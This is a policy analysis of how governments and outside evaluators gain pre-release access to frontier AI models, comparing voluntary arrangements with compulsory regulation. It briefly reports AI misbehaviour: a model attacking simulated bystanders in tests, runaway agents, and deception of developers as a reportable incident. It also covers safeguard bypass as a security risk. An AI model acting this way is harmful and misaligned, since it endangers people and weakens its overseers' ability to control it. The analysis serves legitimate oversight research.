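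The developer still chooses its pre-release evaluators and negotiates their terms. The AI Office can ask about those terms, as it did in August, and a signatory might lose the benefit of the code if its evaluator is obviously under its control. A developer could still satisfy the passage on outside testing by using an evaluator that has good access but no right to publish.

### Who in Europe tested the models of 2026

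No public evidence shows that the AI Office tested any of the 2026 frontier models before release. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, the British institute published its own test results within days. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the AI Office was in regular contact with Anthropic, but that a question about whether it had access to the model went unanswered. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe that Politico asked, only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model.

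Europe's eventual access went to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which doesn't enforce the AI Act. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* reports that the EU obtained access to a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity work in May. Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos late that month, but they then argued for months about the type and scope of that access. According to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, an American export order cut ENISA off in June.

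ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic launched it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA would not get the newer Mythos 5.1. By the same date, the agency was also testing GPT-6 Astra (BDM, *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The British institute had tested Astra before its public release.

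The British institute has no legal powers, but it saw several of the most important models before the EU did. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Act, since the Commission couldn't enforce it until August and the AI Office may have seen more in private talks than it has disclosed. But enforcement wouldn't have helped with Mythos 5.1, because a model that nobody in Europe can use is hard to describe as being on the European market. The Commission, like others, had to negotiate for access to Mythos 5.

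### The American reporting duty that lasted a year

The American government briefly had its own compulsory power over frontier developers. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of industry for national defence. It required companies training the largest models, those using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights, and the results of their safety tests.

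Reporting started in January 2024. Industry groups objected that a government review would slow innovation, and the Commerce Department wouldn't disclose which companies were covered, according to Axios' *Commerce Department starts requiring AI model operators to report key security data* (2024). The public therefore couldn't check whether any particular developer had reported.

The order gave the government only the power to demand information, including a developer's own test results, which developers can choose whether to share under the voluntary memoranda. It didn't give officials the model, and a developer that reported an alarming test result could still release the model.

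The reporting duty ended when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, while the voluntary memoranda survived. Legal compulsion is therefore not necessarily more durable than consent. A president can easily remove a duty that a predecessor created by order, and the developers had their own reasons to continue testing with the government.

### California, New York and Illinois

Three states have since passed laws on frontier developers. California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025, and inspired the other two, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), an analysis of how to implement SB 53. The heaviest duties fall on large developers, which California defines as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

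| Law | What large developers must do | Who sees the results | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report serious incidents and summaries of risks from internal use | The public sees the published documents; state officials see the rest | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | The public sees the framework; state officials see the incident reports | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 |
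| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a safety framework, including how the developer uses outside assessors; commission a yearly independent audit | The public sees the framework | Enacted in July 2026; audits start in 2028 |

#### California: honest paperwork

A safety framework explains how a developer identifies dangerous abilities and what it does about them. SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks, but they must follow what they publish and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Breaking a promise in a voluntary safety policy used to risk only some embarrassment, but it can now lead to a lawsuit.

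For each new frontier model, a large developer also has to publish a summary of its risk assessment and disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved. It doesn't have to involve any, so it could comply by stating that nobody outside the company tested the model.

The redaction rule is better than the terms of some private reviews. A developer can remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and justify the removal as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the full version for five years.

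Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the office is due to publish annual anonymised summaries from 2027. The definition is narrow and includes loss of control of a model if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the test for deception or another part of the definition. Ziosi's analysis concludes that California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

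The same analysis describes SB 53 as "trust but verify", meaning that developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. So far the law relies more on trust than on verification. It protects employees who report dangers, which gives officials one source besides the company, but it doesn't let officials test a model, enter an office or stop a release. It mainly deals with whether developers tell the truth, and it requires them to publish their own account rather than an outsider's findings.

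#### New York: a faster report and a new office

New York's law resembles California's but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish yearly reports. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience with companies that are reluctant to answer questions. Penalties rise to $3 million for a repeated violation.

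The legislature originally passed a stronger version, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition, the law's only power to stop a model. The amended law requires disclosure and punishes false statements. The new office may publish a reviewer's opinion each year, but its first reports will depend heavily on what developers submit.

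#### Illinois: an auditor chosen by the developer

Of the three, only Illinois requires an outside audit. Kalkar and colleagues describe the audits as assessments of catastrophic risk, but the statutory text that Charnock and colleagues quote is narrower. It requires a large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the law's requirements. Without testing whether a model can help build a weapon, an auditor could find that the developer had fully followed its published framework.

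This check may still be worth having, since OpenAI's November agreements with evaluators don't include one. But "retain" means that the developer hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. Illinois could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning the auditors or having someone repeat part of their work.

The audit doesn't have to come before a launch, so a developer might release several models between audits. An auditor who objects to a release can't prevent it.

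### Licensing the reviewers

Other states are trying to improve the supply of reviewers. Kalkar and colleagues list several laws on "independent verification organisations", private bodies that a government licenses to check AI systems. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets a state agency recognise organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods. A companion law requires AI auditors to register by 2029. Connecticut can choose up to five organisations for a pilot programme, and Virginia has asked a commission to study whether the idea would work.

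California's law doesn't require any developer to use a recognised organisation. A licence may help customers tell a serious evaluator from a lenient one, but a licensed evaluator still needs the developer's invitation. Kalkar and colleagues warn that independent evaluation now relies on the goodwill of a few companies, and that requiring reviews without designing the institutions carefully could leave those companies in control of them.

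### Bills in Congress

Several federal proposals would make evaluation compulsory, and they differ most over who would do it. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced by members of both parties in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment every six months by organisations licensed through the Commerce Department. A discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would give most of the licensing to the US centre. Both would rely on private reviewers to check how developers deal with catastrophic risks. The centre would supervise testers and have a say in who is qualified, as well as testing models itself.

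The American AI Security Act of November 2026 would make NSA review of frontier AI models compulsory. It is one of the few proposals that cover both access to models before release and the power to stop a release. The bill is weak on publication because much of the evidence would probably stay classified.

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced an older and even stricter Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers to provide code, training data and weights on request. A developer couldn't release an advanced system without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. The department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has staff used to handling secrets, but it would need many more who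 understand AI models.

By early December 2026 there was no sign that either chamber had passed any of these proposals. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Bills that haven't become law by then lapse, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

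## What compulsion adds, what it costs, and the designs in between

Three kinds of reviewer rely on an AI developer's consent, and four regulators have legal powers over the companies they review:

| Reviewer | Legal basis | Penalty for refusing | Duty of truth | Who may publish | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | Voluntary agreements | None | General crime of lying to a federal agency | Unclear | None |
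| UK institute | Voluntary arrangements | None | No specific duty | The institute, on partly unknown terms | None |
| Private evaluators | Contracts | None for declining a review | Whatever the contract requires | The evaluator, often subject to the developer's redactions or approval | None |
| Nuclear regulator (NRC) | Licensing law | Fines, prison for wilful violations, loss of the licence | Complete and accurate information, and a duty to volunteer bad news | The NRC, by default | Can shut a reactor |
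| Drug regulator (FDA) | Approval requirement and inspection law | No approval, or a ban on drugs from the plant | False data is a crime | The FDA, irregularly for refusals | Can refuse approval or halt a trial |
| US bank examiners | Banking law | Daily fines, loss of the charter | Answers under oath | Normally nobody | Enforcement orders, loss of the charter |
| European Commission | AI Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines for misleading answers | Probably the Commission, without trade secrets | Can demand withdrawal from the market; power before launch is disputable |

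The legal powers tend to come together. All four regulators can punish refusals and false answers, and all four can stop a company in some way. Publication doesn't necessarily come with these powers. Bank examiners may look into everything a bank does, but the public normally sees none of their findings. The UK institute can't compel anyone to give it a model, yet it reported that GPT-6 Astra had attacked simulated bystanders in almost a third of runs. The FDA's access to drug data stayed much the same through 2025 and 2026, while the agency started, stopped and restarted publishing its refusals to approve drugs.

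A parliament that gives officials a right to test unreleased models therefore shouldn't expect to read the results unless the law also provides for that. Seven cases are too few to establish a general rule, and some involve special reasons for secrecy, such as the fear of bank runs. But they show that a reviewer can have either access or publication without the other.

The US centre can't compel a developer to answer its questions, but a developer that knowingly gave it a false answer would probably be committing a crime. This protection is limited, because the law against false statements generally doesn't punish a company for not disclosing something it wasn't asked about.

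### The case for staying voluntary

Developers already give reviewers things that lawmakers might not think to ask for, including models without safeguards and full written reasoning. In August 2026 Narayan, the British AI minister, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western developers, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Britain had no law requiring this access, yet it had more than the EU, which did have a law. Within weeks Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute.

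A law could require the same things. Hurel and colleagues point out that the European code of practice already commits its signatories to give outside evaluators model versions without safeguards where appropriate. They also cite research that found large differences between developers, some of which gave outsiders almost no access to unreleased models. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and its co-signatories objected that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". A legal minimum would mainly affect the least willing developers, and the others could still offer more.

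But companies might stop offering more than the law requires. Once officials can fine a company for a misleading answer, its lawyers will want to read every answer first, and an engineer who used to message a tester about an odd result may have to wait for permission. JPMorgan's examiners had full legal access but got blanket assurances. Brundage and colleagues, who want audits of AI developers, say one of the main dangers is that audits could become "a checkbox exercise".

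This is a good objection, but developers' lawyers are involved in voluntary reviews too. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, for example, already controls which employees the evaluators may interview. A law can also make candour safer, as the American protection for banks' legal advice does. But a law can't make an engineer curious about a strange result, so joint research of the kind Anthropic and the UK institute did on Mythos 5 probably has to stay voluntary, even if developers can be required to hand over models and documents.

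#### Who would use the powers?

A right to inspect a model's weights is of little use to an agency with nobody who can analyse them. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector because universities can't match the pay. Government agencies can't match it either.

The two government institutes show how much money and staff matter. The US centre has about $15 million this year if one counts half of a two-year loan, and the UK institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The developers' own reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, and none from the US centre. Since both depend on consent, legal powers can't explain the difference. (Secrecy might explain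 some of it, because the American testers may have found flaws that nobody published.)

A shortage of experts is therefore a reason to hire more of them, whether access is voluntary or compulsory. Legislation can help pay for them through fees, which the NRC and FDA charge the companies they regulate. It can also let regulators appoint outside experts, as the European Commission can. In Congress, a draft House bill would authorise $100 million for the US centre, but Transformer reports that a bill lawmakers advanced in June was limited to $20 million by a budget ceiling.

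#### More reviewers, more ways to leak

Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts to map the security risks of letting outsiders test a closed model. They sort them into seven categories:

- **Model theft:** someone copies the weights.
- **Capability reconstruction:** someone uses what the access reveals to rebuild the model's abilities, for instance by training an imitation on its outputs.
- **Model manipulation:** someone with permission to change the model tampers with it.
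- **Safety bypass:** a test produces a working way round the safeguards, and criminals get hold of it.
- **Accidental exposure:** a reviewer leaves sensitive material where others can read it.
- **Credential compromise:** a thief uses a reviewer's password.
- **Access persistence:** an account still works after the review has ended.

The remedies include giving each tester only what the test requires and setting an expiry date on every account. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of an audit team could read the most sensitive files on site, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. They also suggest that an AI model could summarise documents too secret to share, though an auditor would then have to trust the summary.

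Compulsion could reduce some of these risks and increase others. Officials who leak trade secrets can go to prison. But if Washington, Brussels and London each demanded a copy of the weights, thieves would have three more places to steal them from. The European rule that can make a developer stop logging evaluators' activity protects the test questions, but it could also keep the developer from noticing a stolen password. Government testers also make mistakes, as happened with the UK institute's runaway agents in July 2026.

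The obvious compromise is a legal right to test the model on the developer's machines, but not to take it away, much as Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors examine reactors on site. Secret test questions are harder to protect on the developer's machines, so the developer would have to give testers a part of its system that its own staff can't monitor, and someone trustworthy would have to keep the logs.

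### What a country without major developers can demand

Britain could make access to a model a condition of selling it there, much as the FDA blocks drugs from an Indian factory that refuses an inspection.

There is some evidence that this works on AI developers. In October 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, announced that ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, had changed their practices or promised to, according to Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026). The regulator can demand information and impose large fines. But it asked for changes that were fairly easy to make, such as clearer explanations and better assessments of safeguards, so we can infer little about whether a developer would hand over an unreleased model.

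Whether a developer stays in Britain can depend on how much it expects a compulsory review to cost. Suppose, for illustration, that it makes £300 million a year from British customers, and that the review costs it £10 million in staff time and security and adds a one in a thousand chance of a leak that would cost £50 billion. The expected loss from leaks is £50 million, so complying costs £60 million and the developer stays. If it thinks the chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is £500 million and it does better to leave. A country that wants to use its market as leverage therefore needs testers with very good security. The developer could also launch a month late in Britain and on time everywhere else, in which case the delay would mostly hurt British customers.

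A condition of sale doesn't reach models that a company uses only internally or, like Mythos 5.1, doesn't offer in the country. It is also weak against open-weight models, because a developer that gives its weights away may have no British sales to lose. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers are releasing more and more of these models, and that the models are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards. Foreign governments can also oppose such conditions. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

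A country can also attach conditions to things other than sales:

- **Supplying banks.** Rohit Dhawan, an adviser to the British finance ministry, suggested designating AI companies as "critical" providers to the finance sector, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK banks face cybersecurity risks amid restricted access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026). This would bring them under financial regulators, as Britain had just done with four American cloud companies. It wouldn't need a new AI law, but those regulators care about whether banks' suppliers are reliable, which is some distance from biological weapons.
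- **Training in the country.** An Australian parliamentary committee proposed that companies training frontier models in Australia should have to give its signals intelligence agency early access to new models, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. A developer could avoid this by training elsewhere, so it depends on how badly the company wants Australian data centres.
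- **Buying chips.** Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that only developers who accept oversight should be able to accumulate the advanced chips that frontier training needs. Many steps in the supply chain for these chips involve only one to three companies worldwide, so refusals would be hard to get around. The proposal assumes that progress will keep depending on enormous amounts of computing power, and it gives most of the leverage to the United States and a few allies. Britain couldn't do it alone.

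### Limits in the American constitution

Congress has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, but the Constitution restricts how officials may search a company and what they may do with its secrets.

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects businesses as well as homes. If the owner refuses entry, an inspector usually needs a warrant. Warrants for safety inspections are fairly easy to get, since the Supreme Court held in Marshall v. Barlow's (1978) that officials needn't suspect a particular violation. They can instead show that they chose the business under a neutral inspection plan.

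"Closely regulated" businesses are an exception. In New York v. Burger (1987), police had inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law meant to stop trade in stolen cars, and had found stolen vehicles. The Court upheld the search and set three conditions for such laws:

1. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
2. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
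3. The law must be an adequate substitute for a warrant. It has to tell owners that inspections will happen and what they cover, and it has to limit inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

The Court read the exception narrowly in Los Angeles v. Patel (2015). A city ordinance made hotels show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and a hotelier who refused could go to jail for up to six months. By five votes to four, the Court struck it down because hoteliers could not have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. It noted that it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards.

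AI isn't on that list, and it lacks liquor's long history of regulation. But in Donovan v. Dewey (1981), the mining case, the Court remarked that a new industry with enormous potential safety problems could qualify without such a history, and gave nuclear power as an example. A law on frontier developers would have a better chance if Congress first regulated them in detail and specified when inspectors may come and what they may examine. Even then, the government would have to explain why inspections must be unannounced. The need for surprise is plausible when checking whether a company monitors its internal agents, but less so when testing a model, which will change little in a week.

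Patel allows broad information powers. Officials can demand documents by subpoena as long as the company can ask a judge to review the demand before it faces a penalty. But a developer that litigates for three weeks may release the model before the dispute is resolved. An approval requirement mostly avoids this problem, because the company can't release the model until it has supplied the evidence.

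#### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without paying. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property in this sense. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides approved, and objected when the agency wanted to disclose some of the data and use it to assess competitors' products.

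Whether there was a taking depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data. From 1972 to 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as trade secrets, so breaking that promise could be a taking. After 1978, the law told companies in advance how the agency might use and disclose their data. Monsanto accepted those terms in exchange for permission to sell, so it had no takings claim for the later data. Even for the earlier data, Monsanto could seek compensation but not an order blocking disclosure.

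For AI, this suggests that Congress should say in advance what a regulator may publish. A regulator that promises a developer secrecy and later publishes the developer's secrets might owe it a great deal of money. Reading the secrets in confidence is much safer legally, because they remain secret. A reviewer's own conclusion that a model writes working malware is probably not the developer's trade secret, though the developer's internal test results might be.

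Later cases make it harder to argue that the government can demand any secret it wants in exchange for permission to sell a product. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that let the state publish the ingredients of each cigarette brand. In Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015), the Supreme Court said that selling raisins isn't a special benefit for which the government can demand something in return, and it distinguished Monsanto as a case about hazardous substances. A regulator would want to argue that frontier models are more like the pesticides in Monsanto than like raisins. Courts don't appear to have decided the question.

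### Designs between consent and compulsion

Governments can improve voluntary access without building an agency like the NRC. Each of these designs addresses some of the same four questions: whether the reviewer can get access, whether the developer has to tell the truth, whether the reviewer can publish, and whether anyone can stop the product.

#### A memorandum with a publication right

An institute could ask developers to sign a memorandum that lets it publish its findings from the day a model is released. The developer would get ten working days to correct errors, and could remove only descriptions of unrepaired flaws, details of the model's design and instructions for causing harm. The institute would state whether the removals affected its conclusions. It would have to keep the right to publish even if the developer withdrew.

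This only partly addresses publication, because a court usually won't enforce a memorandum. It doesn't address access, honesty or stopping a release. The text of the memorandum should also be public. Transformer reports that in May 2026 the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the US centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

Developers' promises also can't protect an institute from its own government. According to Transformer, the administration stopped the US centre from publishing its model assessments in June. The centre still published a report on Kimi K3 with the UK institute in July, so the ban must have had exceptions or started later.

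#### Naming refusers

The list MPs requested in 2024 of developers that refused access would work better as a routine register than as an occasional public rebuke. Each entry could give the model, the version, the dates on which the institute requested and received it, and the number of days left before release. The register would then show late deliveries as clearly as refusals. Developers should be able to add their reasons, because readers of a register for September 2026 might otherwise have blamed them for something the White House had requested.

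A minister or a parliamentary committee should publish the register, so that the institute doesn't have to accuse the companies it works with. Publishing it helps only with access, and only with developers that care about their reputation in the country concerned.

#### Access as a condition of government purchasing

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits in their purchasing contracts, with especially strong requirements in health and defence. Under FedRAMP, an American precedent, companies that sell cloud services to federal agencies have generally needed an independent security assessment. The seller usually chooses and pays the assessor, as the factories in Gujarat did, so an AI version should let the government choose.

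A government purchasing contract can require access, and it also gives the company a reason to be honest. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly deceives the US government to get paid can owe three times the government's losses plus penalties. An employee who knows about the deception can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered.

The government can refuse to buy a model, but this doesn't stop anyone else from using it. Publication needs its own clause, and a government that depends on a product may be reluctant to publicize the product's faults. A developer could also supply a well-tested older model and keep the newest one for private customers.

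#### A legal power held in reserve

Narayan said in August that binding rules could follow if the voluntary system stopped protecting the public. But a new law can take a year or more, and Labour had been promising one since 2024, so a developer a week from launch had little reason to worry about this threat to legislate.

With a reserve power, Parliament would pass the law first and leave it dormant. A minister could activate it by order for a particular developer that refused to supply a model or supplied it less than, say, ten working days before release. The order might lapse after a year. Developers that cooperate would notice no difference, so most of the informal contact with testers could continue.

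A compulsory power that a minister can activate would give reviewers access, and would also deter companies from lying if the law punishes false answers. Publication and the power to stop a release would need separate provisions. The main weakness is that the minister may hesitate to activate the power against a company that is about to invest in Britain, or when the US government objects. An automatic trigger would help, but the minister could then no longer excuse a harmless delay.

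#### A cooperative institute and a separate regulator

In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a new regulator, separate from the UK institute, that could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and tests, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable. Developers of high-risk systems would have to give independent evaluators meaningful access, and a significant change to a system would trigger a new assessment.

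The attraction is that engineers could keep talking freely to testers who can't punish them. Whether they would depends on how much the institute tells the regulator. If it passes on everything, developers will treat it as the regulator's investigator and call their lawyers. But if the regulator hears nothing, it might approve a model that the institute's testers know to be dangerous.

Aviation offers a partial solution. Since 1976 NASA, the American space agency, has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and others, with funding from the aviation regulator, the FAA. People report their own mistakes, NASA removes their names, and the FAA generally doesn't use the reports to punish anyone, except where they concern crimes or accidents. The FAA can do without the reports as evidence because it has inspectors and many other sources of information. A new AI regulator would have few such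 sources at first and would be tempted to take what it needed from the institute's files. A reasonable rule might keep informal conversations and early results confidential, but require the institute to report any finding above a level of danger that ministers had published in advance.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights prefers a single body that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. That avoids the problem of handing over from a tester to a separate enforcer. But lawyers at the firm Brabners object that one body covering every sector might lack specialist knowledge (Ludlam, Beard and O’Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*). It would also lose the benefit of a tester with no enforcement powers.

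American lawmakers are also moving towards a regulator. By early December there were three proposals for a new one in the Commerce Department, with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before each advanced model's release. Commerce is an awkward choice because its main mission is economic growth, and the old Atomic Energy Commission showed what can happen to an alarming study when an agency wants its industry to grow. At least one developer accepts that government should be able to block models. On 30 November Dario Amodei proposed independent testing, government power to block unsafe models, and evaluators embedded in the companies (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*).

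A separate regulator with these powers would settle the questions about access and stopping a release. It would also settle the question about honesty if the law punished false statements. The British committee says the public is entitled to know who sets the limits and on what evidence. For the public to learn this, the bill would need to specify who publishes the findings and when.
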